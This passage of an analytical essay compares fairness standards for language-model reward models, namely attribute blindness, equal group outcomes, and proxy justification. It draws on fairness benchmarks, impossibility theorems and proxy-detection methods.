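The last argument is that a model stripped of everything correlated with a group would be much less useful. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, give this a mathematical form for yes-or-no predictions. Let $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ be the shares of two groups for whom the true answer is yes. If a model's internal representation contains no information about group membership, it must predict yes for the same share $p$ of each group. Its error rate in a group is then at least the distance between $p$ and the true share, so the two error rates satisfy

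$$e_0 + e_1 \ge |p - \pi_0| + |p - \pi_1| \ge |\pi_0 - \pi_1|$$

If 60% of one group and 30% of the other have a disease, the error rates must add up to at least 30 percentage points, however good the data.

They also measured the loss in performance on tabular data, using the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Removing all group information reduced this from 0.89 to 0.79 on the Adult dataset, from 0.90 to 0.71 on the Dutch dataset, and from 0.85 to 0.67 on Communities & Crime. None of these experiments involved reward models, but a similar loss could occur there. The language of a prompt is correlated with national origin, and a reward model that could not use it would have no basis for scoring Spanish answers higher when the question is in Spanish.

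This argument counts against removing all group information, but attribute blindness is not the only alternative. When Parikh and colleagues removed group information only among people with the same true outcome, the three figures were 0.86, 0.89 and 0.85, close to those of the unconstrained models. A legal counterpart is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had outscored minority candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that, to do so, the city needed strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

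### When other features carry the same information

The obvious objection is that banning a word achieves little if other features carry the same information. In the letters example, retraining without the group's name increased the penalty on dialect. Garg and colleagues accept a mild form of this objection, since they call word-swapping a first step and expect it to reveal only some of the problems.

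Defenders can reply that the remaining difference may reflect facts that ought to count. Parikh and colleagues show that even when a model relies only on relevant features, an observer may be able to infer group membership from it, because symptoms or rates of disease differ between groups. But they also warn that a model may use group membership as a shortcut in place of those features. Somebody has to find out which is happening, and a swap test is not enough to tell.

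Another reply is that developers can remove bad features one at a time. If a reward model gives a lower score to a correct answer because it is in African American Language, the developer should remove that penalty, because dialect has no bearing on whether the answer is correct. Removing it doesn't commit the developer to equal results across groups. The penalty is the same kind of mistake as a bonus for needless length, and the developer can test for it with pairs of texts that differ only in dialect. The moral argument also still holds, since the reason for removing the penalty doesn't depend on anyone's race.

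However, defenders who reply in this way can no longer claim that they don't need a theory of which correlates are innocent. They need one, at least for the task at hand, to call dialect a bad feature and clarity a good one. They probably also need to think about groups to decide which features to check. A reward model may respond to thousands of features of a text, and the main reason to check dialect before, say, semicolon use is that we know who speaks it.

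So defenders of attribute blindness who give this reply concede that developers must examine proxies, but not that a proxy's effect on a group is itself a reason to remove it. They can stop examining the stockroom's height requirement once it is clear that tall workers reach the shelves more easily. Someone who wants each proxy justified would also ask whether step stools would let shorter workers reach the shelves too.

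### When the attribute should matter

A different objection is that some tasks require a model to treat groups differently. The US military draft has applied to men and not to women, so a reward model that prefers the same answer when a man and a woman each ask whether they could be drafted will be wrong about one of them.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 were built on the assumption that models should ignore group differences. They built eight of their own, each with 1,000 questions for which the right answer distinguishes between two groups and 1,000 for which it does not. Four concern facts: religious populations, occupations, US law and religious persecution. In one legal question, a clothing shop bans headwear, and the model must say whether the shop could forbid an interviewee to wear a baseball cap, a hijab or neither. The answer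 is the cap, because employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice. The other four depend on values, such as whether an insult does more harm when it repeats a stereotype, or whether employers should try to hire more Black management analysts.

Each question offers two groups and a "same for both" option. On questions that call for a distinction, let $A$ be the number of times the model picks the right group, $B$ the wrong group, and $C$ "same for both". On the other questions, let $D$ and $E$ be the numbers of times it wrongly picks one group or the other. The two scores are

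$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A+B+C}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

The first score measures how often a model recognises a difference that matters, and the second falls when the model also draws distinctions where it should not. Random guessing gives one third on both. A model that always picked a group, and picked the right one whenever a difference mattered, would get 1 on the first and 0.5 on the second.

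Wang and colleagues tested ten models from late 2024, in the Llama-3.1, Mistral, Gemma-2, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 families. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o looked fairest on two ordinary fairness tests, with scores of 0.95 to 1.0 and 0.97 to 0.99, but they rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new benchmarks. More capable models did better on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. Telling three of the larger models to be unbiased lowered their DiffAware scores in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then deny it. Prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences led them to draw distinctions where none belonged.

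The problem persists in newer models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, ran the four value-based benchmarks on ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They compared direct answers with answers after a follow-up prompt (two versions told the model to avoid bias, and a third only repeated the question) and with a two-step method in which the model first decides whether group membership is relevant. The results for GPT-5.6 Luna, in per cent, were:

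| Benchmark | DiffAware, direct | DiffAware, after follow-up | DiffAware, two-step | Accuracy on all questions, direct | Accuracy on all questions, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17.2 | 0.8 | 41.9 | 57.1 | 68.9 |
| Harmful phrases | 27.1 | 12.0 | 43.6 | 59.5 | 68.9 |
| Affirmative action | 76.8 | 24.8 | 89.7 | 60.4 | 51.9 |
| Cultural appropriation | 39.8 | 11.6 | 55.8 | 67.9 | 60.5 |

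Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. Their accuracy results are more mixed. On affirmative action, the model decided in the first step that 96.7% of the questions called for a distinction, when only half did. On these questions, the method led the model to notice more differences but did not improve its judgement of when they matter.

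*DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3-8B similarly called for distinctions too often when asked only whether a correct answer depends on recognising group differences. The model said yes for 88.6% of prompts, when the correct answer was yes for 50.2%. Fine-tuning improved its judgement but made some of its explanations worse. In one example, the tuned model correctly allowed a Catholic diocese to favour Catholic candidates for a religious education post, but added that Catholics have superior moral understanding. Pan and colleagues needed another round of training to reduce such cases.

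Exact scores on these benchmarks deserve little weight. Tang and colleagues tried 22 combinations of answer format and output order on 13 models. For a typical model and benchmark, these choices explained about 90% of the variation in DiffAware across runs, and they often changed which model scored highest.

The objection does not depend on the scores, and defenders of attribute blindness have a good answer to part of it. On the affirmative-action questions, "no additional effort is needed for either group" counts as a wrong answer when Black workers are underrepresented in a well-paid occupation. Someone who believes in anticlassification would choose that answer on principle, so a low score on these questions shows disagreement with the benchmark's values rather than an error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people with other values may want different benchmarks.

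The factual questions are harder to dismiss, because a model that ignores the group gets the law or the statistics wrong. So defenders need an exception for cases where the attribute is relevant. Tang and colleagues include one in their definition, and Demir and colleagues create one by labelling prompt pairs as invariant, dependent or agnostic. The exception is reasonable, but it requires someone to judge relevance, which the simple rule was supposed to avoid. Demir and colleagues call their labels contestable and plan to withhold their evaluation rubrics to avoid presenting them as the truth about which requests should be invariant.

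### Where the standard fits

Attribute blindness best suits a reward model that trains a general assistant on requests where group membership is irrelevant, such as fixing code or planning a week's meals. Users may mention their race or sex in passing, but there is rarely a serious argument for changing the advice. A developer can also generate thousands of test pairs.

The standard is a weaker safeguard when a reward model ranks people's own writing, as in hiring, because the texts it compares then differ in dialect and names. It is still a sensible minimum there, since a ranking that changes when "Black" becomes "white" is unacceptable whatever one thinks about proxies. Developers in the United States may also find the standard attractive now that the federal government has turned against disparate-impact liability, but that does not make it adequate for hiring.

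A developer who adopts this standard should state which attributes and words the test covers, and decide before running it which requests are exempt and why. The test should swap words in users' descriptions of themselves, in mentions of other people in the prompt, and in the responses. When the swapped word is in the prompt, the developer should check whether the gap between two responses' scores changes, not whether the raw scores do. The results should include the largest changes as well as the average, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. Changing any word may also shift scores, so the developer needs a baseline from harmless swaps, such as "Tuesday" for "Thursday". The standard doesn't require evidence about dialect or average scores by group.

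## The case for requiring equal results across groups

A reward model can give the same score whenever words for a protected attribute are swapped and still serve some groups worse than others. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, explained how similar harm can arise when employers use data on past employees to choose new ones. Biased labels, skewed samples and crude features can all harm a group, even if nobody intends it and the model never uses the protected attribute. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) summarises this argument for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. If this is right, a ban on using the attribute misses much of the harm, and some people conclude that fairness requires equal results.

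### How preference data can harm a group

An employer who wants "good" employees has to pick something measurable, such as length of service, and different measures can favour different groups. For a reward model, a good response is usually one that an annotator preferred over another. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticises these comparisons for omitting why the annotator chose a response, how strong the preference was, and whether it was a personal taste or a view about the public good. An annotator may reject one answer because it is wrong and another because of its dialect, and the two labels will look the same.

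Labels can also carry prejudice. If an employer has always rejected graduates of historically Black colleges, a model trained on those decisions will learn to reject them too. Likewise, if annotators mark down African American Language, the reward model will learn the penalty without any mention of race. Labels can also be unreliable for reasons other than prejudice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often have no settled view on the questions they answer. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Such a filter would affect groups unequally if inconsistency were more common in some of them, for instance among people working in a second language, though this result isn't itself evidence of bias against a group.

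Skewed samples can do harm even when every label is sincere. Suppose 80% of annotators belong to group A and 20% to group B. On some question, 80% of A's members prefer response $y_1$ and 80% of B's prefer $y_2$. The share of all annotators who prefer $y_1$ is

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

and the Bradley-Terry model fits this with a score lead of $\ln(0.68/0.32) \approx 0.75$ for $y_1$. The reward model now ranks $y_1$ first for everyone, which matches 80% of A's choices and 20% of B's. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) reports that models do mispredict minority annotators even when they capture the majority well.

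Whether an unrepresentative workforce is unfair depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that if annotators only stand in for the designers, there is no reason for them to represent the public. If they supply evidence that the designers lack, a narrow workforce is a problem to the extent that it misses some of that evidence. If they have some authority over how the model behaves, representation matters for its own sake.

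Employers often rely on a university's reputation because it is easy to check, and so overlook skilled people from groups that are less likely to attend famous universities. A reward model has more detail to use because it processes the whole text. But annotators in a hurry may judge an answer by its polish, and the model will then learn to reward polish.

Even an accurate model can do harm. The software company Evolv found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors of how soon an employee would quit, but dropped this feature because it could be highly correlated with race. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how strong such a correlation must be before it is worrying, or how relevant a feature must be to justify its use. A reward model can present the same difficulty if it favours mainstream English because annotators really do prefer it.

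### Why look at effects

These problems are hard to find by measuring how well a model predicts. Barocas and Selbst point out that when a model is trained on biased data, there is no unbiased data to compare it with, so it will do well on standard tests of validity. Developers usually test reward models on comparisons held out of training. If the same annotators supplied those comparisons, penalizing dialect will make the model look more accurate.

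Examining the features doesn't help much either. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) describes a lender whose algorithm uses the type of phone people own to predict whether they will repay. Buying a new phone is unlikely to change anyone's risk of default, so the phone must stand for something else, which could be income or a protected characteristic. Gillis proposes that the lender fix its pricing rule, and that a regulator then apply the rule to hypothetical borrowers and judge the resulting differences. The regulator can keep the borrowers' data secret so that the lender cannot tune the rule to pass. An auditor could test a reward model the same way, since it can score any text.

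An outsider who can obtain a reward model's scores can test it by swapping words, or by rewriting a text in another dialect, without knowing how the model works. It is therefore too strong to say, on this view, that effects are the only thing an outsider can reliably check. The main advantage of comparing results is that it can reveal a disadvantage caused by features nobody thought to test, but it doesn't identify the cause. Gillis also says that raw disparities are rarely of interest in themselves, and would ask whether the rule treats similar borrowers alike, or whether it widens disparities relative to some baseline.

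### Which results should be equal?

A lender's results are the prices borrowers pay. A reward model's results are less obvious, because most people never see its scores.

One candidate is agreement with people's preferences. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, take pairs of responses to the same prompt and count how often the reward model ranks them as the user did:

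$$\alpha(s) = \frac{\text{pairs that the model and the users in group } s \text{ rank alike}}{\text{all pairs that users in group } s \text{ ranked}}$$

The disparity is the difference between the highest and lowest $\alpha(s)$. This measure suits a general assistant, whose users may want different things. In the PRISM survey, Black participants tended to put more weight on creativity and personalisation than others. But a single reward model cannot match everyone's preferences. If the groups disagree on every question as they did about $y_1$ and $y_2$, the model can equalise agreement only by matching each group's preference half the time, which gives both groups 50% agreement.

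Equal results could also mean equal scores for content associated with different groups, such as opinions common among their members or answers in their dialect. This requirement matters most when a reward model ranks people's own writing. It is a poor general rule because some differences in content justify different scores.

The quality of the trained policy's responses is the measure closest to what users experience. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) similarly measures final decisions. It uses a fairness reward model to favour fairer reasoning by a small Llama model, and reports smaller gaps between groups than a majority vote over 32 attempts, with no loss of accuracy. Those tasks had correct answers, but with open-ended advice someone has to judge the quality for each group. A gap in the policy's responses may also come from its earlier training, so it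 does not show that the reward model is at fault.

### Why average scores mislead

It is tempting to take the prompts that each group writes, score the responses and compare the averages. But preference training leaves a constant $c(x)$ undetermined for every prompt. If groups $G$ and $G'$ write different prompts, adding these constants changes the gap between their averages by

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim X_G}[c(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X_{G'}}[c(x)]$$

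where $X_G$ is the distribution of prompts from group $G$. A developer could choose the constants to make the gap zero, or enormous.

This is a serious problem for an audit by Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*. They have good reason to look beyond word swaps, because groups may ask different questions and users rarely state their race or sex. They define fairness as equal average scores across groups whose texts are equally good. To test this, they treated academic fields as occupational groups and collected 2,000 papers from each of eight fields on a preprint server. Each prompt asked for an abstract for a paper's title, and the response was the paper's original abstract. Eight reward models scored all the abstracts.

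Every model's average score differed significantly between fields, with 23 to 26 of the 28 pairs of fields differing in pairwise tests. The F-statistic, which compares variation between fields with variation within them, ranged from 70 to 518. With 16,000 abstracts, that means the field accounts for roughly 3% to 18% of the variation in a model's scores. Five of the other seven models ranked the fields much as Nvidia's Nemotron did, with correlations above 0.8, so the differences are not random noise. But every title was a different prompt, so the differences may be in the constants, which need not affect a trained policy.

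Song and colleagues also conclude that better reward models are fairer. They divide the largest gap between fields by the model's average score, which gives values from 9.78% to 262.89%, and −111.52% for a model whose average was negative. This measure depends on where the scale's zero is. If two groups average 1 and 2, the result is 67%, but adding 10 to every score reduces it to about 9%. Nemotron, the top model on a standard benchmark, has the second-smallest gap on this measure but the second-largest F-statistic.

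A measure avoids the problem if it compares only responses to the same prompt, as the agreement rate and a win rate do. Elle used another method, turning the scores for all possible answers to a survey question into probabilities that add up to one, which cancels the constant. The test on abstracts could also work if each prompt had two responses, the real abstract and a deliberately worsened copy. The auditor would then check whether the model picks the real one equally often in every field.

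### An audit of nine attributes

Li and colleagues used the PRISM ratings to compute agreement rates for nine reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. For each attribute, the table shows the range of disparities across the models. They excluded categories such as "prefer not to say", so the smallest groups do not include these.

| Attribute | People in smallest group | Disparity in agreement (percentage points) |
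|---|---|---|
| Religion | 3 | 7.8–16.1 |
| English proficiency | 5 | 4.2–11.1 |
| Ethnicity | 8 | 3.5–8.4 |
| Location | 43 | 2.7–8.1 |
| Marital status | 21 | 2.0–7.3 |
| Education | 3 | 2.5–6.0 |
| Gender | 20 | 0.8–5.6 |
| Age | 95 | 1.0–5.4 |
| Employment | 43 | 1.3–5.3 |

The largest disparities may be unreliable because PRISM has only three Sikh and five Hindu participants, and the gap between the highest and lowest groups tends to grow when some groups are tiny. If a group supplied 100 independent comparisons and the true agreement rate was 60%, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points. For one model, a 10.1-point disparity by religion was not statistically significant. The evidence is stronger for ethnicity, where the differences were significant for all nine models, and for location, where they were significant for eight. But the test treats comparisons as independent,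 although each participant supplied many.

They also asked language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, in at most 50 words, and had reward models score the answers. Every group answered the same questions, so the constants cancel. In the main results, non-religious answers averaged −6.33, Muslim answers −7.08 and Buddhist answers −7.23. Answers written as a non-binary person averaged −6.02, against −5.57 for men and −5.47 for women. These gaps show how reward models react to GPT-4o's idea of each group, which may be a stereotype. The regional pattern was different in a check on real statements about civic values, where Canadian statements scored near the bottom and Italian ones at the top. In the simulated set, North American answers had been among the highest-scoring.

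### Making everyone worse off

To repair a reward model, Li and colleagues continue its training on pairs of these simulated answers, $a^1$ and $a^2$, that come from different groups and receive very different scores. Their method, Fair Reward Modeling (FaRM), minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r_\theta(x,a^1) - r_\theta(x,a^2))^2\big] + \lambda\,\|\theta - \theta^{(0)}\|^2$$

The first term pushes the two scores together, and the second keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ close to their original values $\theta^{(0)}$. With $\lambda = 0$, a useless model that gives every response the same score is optimal, because it treats all groups equally.

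For a Llama model with three billion parameters, the average disparity in agreement fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points. Benchmark accuracy also fell, from 91.6 to 81.8 on chat, from 84.9 to 73.9 on harder chat and from 94.5 to 86.1 on reasoning. The mean squared difference between paired scores dropped from 2.67 to 0.45, but multiplying every score by 0.41 would produce the same drop without changing any ranking.

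A model can narrow the gap between groups by serving all of them worse, which critics of equality as a goal call levelling down. Suppose a reward model agrees with one group 70% of the time and with another 60%. If it decided half of all pairs by coin toss, the rates would fall to 60% and 55%, which would halve the gap but leave both groups worse off. FaRM does not seem to work only in this way, because agreement rose for groups that the model had served badly, but its benchmark losses are too large to ignore.

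A better aim is to raise the lowest agreement rate, since a coin toss does badly by that standard. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) finds that giving more weight to groups the model has served badly so far leaves the worst-off group better off than plain averaging does. In a *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) experiment with a 1% minority, the minority's win rate was 34%, compared with 33% under an earlier method, while the majority's held steady or improved. The gain is small, and the groups were different weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness rather than real people. Still, developers can avoid levelling down if they report each group's results as well as the gap between them.

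Checking for equal results requires knowing who belongs to which group, which most preference datasets do not record. The categories can also be crude, and Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) criticise collapsing gender, race or sexuality into a single variable. However, an audit needs this information only for its test set, not for every user or annotator. The test set still has to be large, because estimating a 60% agreement rate to within 3 points takes about 1,000 independent comparisons for each group, and more to study combinations such as older Black women as well.

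### When the groups differ

Suppose now that a model scores people by the probability that they have some property, such as being qualified for a job. Let $\pi_t$ be the share of group $t$ who really have it, let $s_t^+$ be their average score, and let $s_t^-$ be the average score of the rest. The group's overall average is

$$\bar{s}_t = (1-\pi_t)\,s_t^- + \pi_t\,s_t^+$$

Parity requires the average score, $\bar{s}_t$, to be the same in every group. Equal error rates, in the version for scores, require the average score of qualified people, $s_t^+$, to be the same in every group, and likewise that of unqualified people, $s_t^-$. Calibration requires, for example, that 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 are qualified, and it implies that $\bar{s}_t$ equals $\pi_t$, the share of the group that is qualified. If this share differs between groups, parity conflicts with calibration,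 and it is compatible with equal error rates only if qualified and unqualified people have the same average score ($s^+ = s^-$).

For calibration and equal error rates, substituting $\pi_t$ for $\bar{s}_t$ gives

$$\pi_t\,(1 - s^+) = (1 - \pi_t)\,s^-$$

Since $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the same in both groups, $\pi_t$ must be too, unless $s^+ = 1$ and $s^- = 0$. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves this theorem: the two requirements are compatible only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. It also shows that coming close to both requires coming close to one of those exceptions. The paper's main example is COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. Critics of COMPAS showed that its errors fell unequally on Black and white defendants, and defenders replied that its scores were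 calibrated.

The theorem matters less for pairwise preferences. The property being predicted is that the user prefers the response listed first, and if the order is random, this is true of 50% of comparisons in every group. All three conditions can then hold if the model predicts each group's choices equally well. If one group is harder to predict, the developer must get better data about that group or discard information about the others to meet all three conditions. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2026), in *Differential Validity in Fair Lending*, argue that such differences in predictive accuracy are themselves a disparity, which lending regulators have neglected.

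When a reward model ranks job applicants, base rates may well differ between groups, so defenders of equal results have to choose which condition to prioritize. The theorem still allows any one of the conditions to be met on its own. An employer worried about overlooking qualified people could reasonably choose equal error rates, although the labels used to identify qualified applicants may be biased too.

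The most common reply to the objection that groups differ in relevant ways is conditional parity, which compares only people who share some permitted characteristic. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* includes a version for reward models, which requires the probability of ranking two responses correctly to be the same across groups once certain "unrestricted" attributes are fixed. Gillis (2020), in *Discriminating Credit Algorithms*, likewise separates permissible disparities from impermissible ones according to whether they come from differences that count as legitimate.

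The result then depends largely on which characteristics are permitted. In the letters example, the score $2q - 1.5d$ leaves a gap of 0.75 between applicants of equal quality. If the comparison also holds dialect fixed, the gap disappears, although the score and its effect on group B's applicants are unchanged. The standard becomes ordinary parity if nothing is held fixed and, in effect, the rule that forbids only the attribute itself if everything except the group's name is. A developer choosing a standard between these extremes has to decide whether the employer is entitled to mark applicants down for dialect.

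## The case for judging each proxy by its justification

A third view is that a reward model may use a feature that correlates with race or sex if there is a reason to use it other than what it reveals about group membership. For example, a hospital may prefer applicants with a nursing licence, even though most nurses are women, because patients need licensed nurses. But it has no such reason to prefer one of two equally clear dialects.

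A developer who adopts this standard has to identify the features that act as proxies and then judge the justification for using each one. Researchers have proposed several precise definitions for identifying proxies, but have mostly left the second step to others.

### Association and influence

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, treat a model as a program built from smaller computations. A computation is a proxy if it is closely associated with the protected attribute and influences the output. Under this definition, a bank that lends only in two mostly white postcodes is using race by proxy, but a bank that lends in one mostly white postcode and one mostly Black postcode is not, even though it could work out race from the same data.

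Their hardest case is a bank that uses postcodes to pick out white applicants and hides this by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest and will probably decline. Suppose it approves keen applicants from white areas and reluctant ones from Black areas. If half of each group is keen, both groups have a 50% approval rate, so comparing approval rates shows no difference. But the bank still infers race from postcodes and uses it to decide who gets a loan.

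To measure association, let $U$ be the output of the suspect computation and $Z$ the protected attribute:

$$d(U,Z) = 1 - \frac{H(U \mid Z) + H(Z \mid U)}{H(U,Z)}$$

$H(U \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty, or entropy, that remains about $U$ once we know $Z$, and $H(U,Z)$ is the total uncertainty about the pair. The measure is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. It must be two-way because a model with enough inputs can nearly always predict race from all of them together, so a one-way measure would flag almost every model.

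For influence, split the program into the suspect computation $p_1$ and the rest, $p_2$. Then draw two people $x$ and $x'$ at random and see how often the decision about the first changes when $p_1$ receives the second person's data:

$$\iota(p_1,p_2) = \Pr_{x,x'}\big[\,p_2(x,\,p_1(x)) \neq p_2(x,\,p_1(x'))\,\big]$$

The detection algorithm computes both numbers for every expression in the program and returns those for which $d$ is at least $\epsilon$ and $\iota$ is at least $\delta$. Datta and colleagues then have a "normative judgment oracle", in practice a human expert, decide which of these proxies are acceptable. For each one the expert rejects, a repair algorithm replaces a nearby expression with a constant, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy the least.

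They tried this on a decision tree that predicts income from US census data without access to gender. The tree's first question was about relationship status, which reveals most people's gender because two of the possible values are "husband" and "wife". They expected an expert to reject this. In a tree for Japanese credit applications, the first question was whether the applicant had a job. The answer was more strongly associated with gender (0.020) than the model's decisions were (0.005), but they thought a lender might have a good defence, since being unemployed affects whether someone can repay. The algorithm can flag both questions, but telling them apart requires judging the reason for using each one.

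### Exempting a variable

Reward models output a number rather than a decision, so the version for linear regression is closer to them. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018), a component of the model $\hat{Y} = \beta_1X_1 + \dots + \beta_nX_n$ is any sum that includes between none and all of each term:

$$P = \alpha_1\beta_1X_1 + \dots + \alpha_n\beta_nX_n, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le 1$$

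Its association with the attribute is their squared correlation, and its influence is its variance relative to the model's:

$$\mathrm{Asc}(P,Z) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(P,Z)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(P)\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)}, \qquad \mathrm{Infl}(P) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(P)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{Y})}$$

In the letters example, the score is $2q - 1.5d$. If quality has a variance of 1, the dialect term has an association of 0.27 with group membership and an influence of 0.11. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05, so the term counts as a proxy. When the developer refits the score without the group's name, the weight on dialect becomes −2.05. The association stays the same, but the influence rises to 0.19.

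They also let a developer declare one variable exempt because its use is justified. A proxy is then exempt if it stops being a proxy when the exempt variable's term is removed, and if its association with the attribute is not much stronger than the exempt variable's. The second condition denies the exemption to proxies that combine the exempt variable with others to predict someone's race much better than that variable does alone.

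They tested this on the Strategic Subject List, which Chicago police used to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting. They fitted a linear model to the scores of 290,085 people and found only weak proxies for race. When they exempted gang membership, every remaining component had an association below 0.033. They exempted it because gang membership is a plausible cause of involvement in violence. The exemption would be much harder to defend if the police recorded Black residents as gang members on thinner evidence, and the calculation would not show whether they did.

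Exempting one variable did little in their other test, because the remaining variables still formed proxies nearly as strong. The model in that test predicts violent crime in 1,994 American communities from 90 variables, none of which directly measures race. A combination of 58 variables had an association of 0.85 with the racial make-up of the community, while the strongest single variable had 0.73. Text probably resembles this case more than the first, because spelling, names, topics and phrasing can each give a small hint about the writer.

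### One feature or several

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a feature's capacity to act as a proxy from how a model uses it. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) proposes a test for this capacity that a lender could run on each input. Sharma works for the lender Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

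The test looks for the value, or range of values, at which a feature gives away the most. If $R$ is a range that contains $n_R$ people, of whom $s_R$ belong to the group, the estimate of proxy capacity is

$$\hat{\kappa} = \max_R \frac{s_R}{n_R}$$

The feature is a proxy if $\hat{\kappa}$ reaches a threshold that depends on the group's share of the population, $\pi$:

$$T(B,\pi) = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

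Here $B$ is a Bayes factor, which is how many times as common the value is in the group as outside it. Fixing $B$ requires equally strong evidence for every group. A flat probability threshold of 95% would instead require a factor of 19 for a group that makes up half the population and about 614 for one that makes up 3%.

In the letters example, dialect has a factor of 6 because it appears in 60% of B's letters and 10% of A's. That makes it a proxy if the developer sets $B$ at 3 (a 75% threshold), but not at 19 (a 95% threshold). Sharma uses both settings for illustration and leaves the choice to the organisation.

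Judging a feature by its most revealing value catches proxies that average measures miss. In simulated data, one feature identified the group only within a narrow range of values. Its correlation with group membership was 0.02, but $\hat{\kappa}$ was 0.78. In the census data that Datta and colleagues used, the test flags "husband" as a proxy for men and "wife" as a proxy for women. Mutual information, an average measure, ranks birth in the United States as a stronger sign of being Asian or Pacific Islander than birth in China, India or Vietnam.

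Sharma also proposes adjusting proxies rather than deleting them. The method adds a correction to the feature, computed from a person's other features and trained to lower $\hat{\kappa}$ without changing the feature more than necessary. In Californian census data, people of "some other race" made up 29% of those without a high-school diploma and 12% of everyone. One adjustment reduced the 29% to 16% and kept about three quarters of what education added to an income prediction. However, the method does not test whether there is a good reason to use education, so it would alter justified and arbitrary features alike.

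These results all concern single features, which leaves a large gap for a reward model. Sharma acknowledges that several features can each fall below the threshold and still together reveal the group, but leaves such combinations to tests of disparate impact.

### Paths through a causal diagram

A causal diagram can express the idea of a good reason more directly. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls a variable "resolving" if the protected attribute influences it in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory. Choice of department might be a resolving variable in the Berkeley admissions case. A score shows unresolved discrimination if a path of arrows leads from the attribute to the score without passing through a resolving variable.

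Their other definition reverses the burden of proof by permitting every path except those that pass through a variable someone has labelled a proxy. They call this the benevolent viewpoint and the first one the sceptical viewpoint. The sceptical viewpoint would forbid a penalty on dialect until the developer justifies it, while the benevolent viewpoint would allow the penalty until someone labels dialect a proxy.

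A path through a proxy need not affect the score, because its effects can cancel. The benevolent definition therefore requires that setting the proxy $P$ to one value or another, written $do(P=p)$, leave the distribution of scores $R$ unchanged:

$$\mathbb{P}(R \mid do(P=p)) = \mathbb{P}(R \mid do(P=p')) \quad \text{for all } p,\,p'$$

Suppose a developer scores letters with a readability tool, and the tool rates a letter in dialect half a point lower than an equally clear letter in mainstream English. If $X$ is the rating, $P$ is 1 for dialect and $\beta = -0.5$ is the effect of dialect on the rating, a linear score that satisfies the condition has the form

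$$R = \lambda\,(X - \beta P)$$

The developer must add the half point back, which is possible only if the model can detect dialect. Removing unresolved discrimination similarly requires access to the protected attribute, unless the developer is willing to remove the justified influences too.

The weak point of this approach is that it depends on a causal diagram. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that it is generally impossible to tell from observed data whether a predictor has unresolved discrimination, even when everyone agrees which variables are resolving. This is less of a problem for dialect in text than for race in people's lives, because a developer can rewrite the same letter in another dialect and measure $\beta$ directly.

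### When a model will find a substitute

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, define a proxy by why it is useful. They imagine a life insurer whose algorithm charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts claims because it suggests a family history of cancer, so it is a proxy for genetic information. The higher prices also fall mostly on Black customers, but race is probably not what makes membership predictive, so membership isn't a proxy for race. An analyst could check this by adding the suspected characteristic to the model. A feature that is only a proxy for that characteristic should then lose its predictive power.

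They argue that algorithms make such proxies "virtually inevitable" when the forbidden attribute predicts the target in a way that the other available data cannot capture more directly. An algorithm without the attribute will then reconstruct it from the remaining data, and if the obvious proxies are removed, it will use less obvious ones. The gene for Huntington's disease meets this condition because it causes the disease. Sex meets it in car insurance if girls drive more carefully than boys and insurers cannot measure how carefully people drive. But if an employer needs tall workers, an algorithm that has the applicants' heights gains nothing by guessing their sex. So a model will not always find a proxy when the attribute predicts the target.

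Whether preference data meets the condition depends on whose group membership we mean. Suppose annotators mark down letters that name group B, and the developer hides the group's name. Nothing else in the letter directly records this reaction, so the condition holds and the model shifts part of the penalty onto dialect, as in the refitted score.

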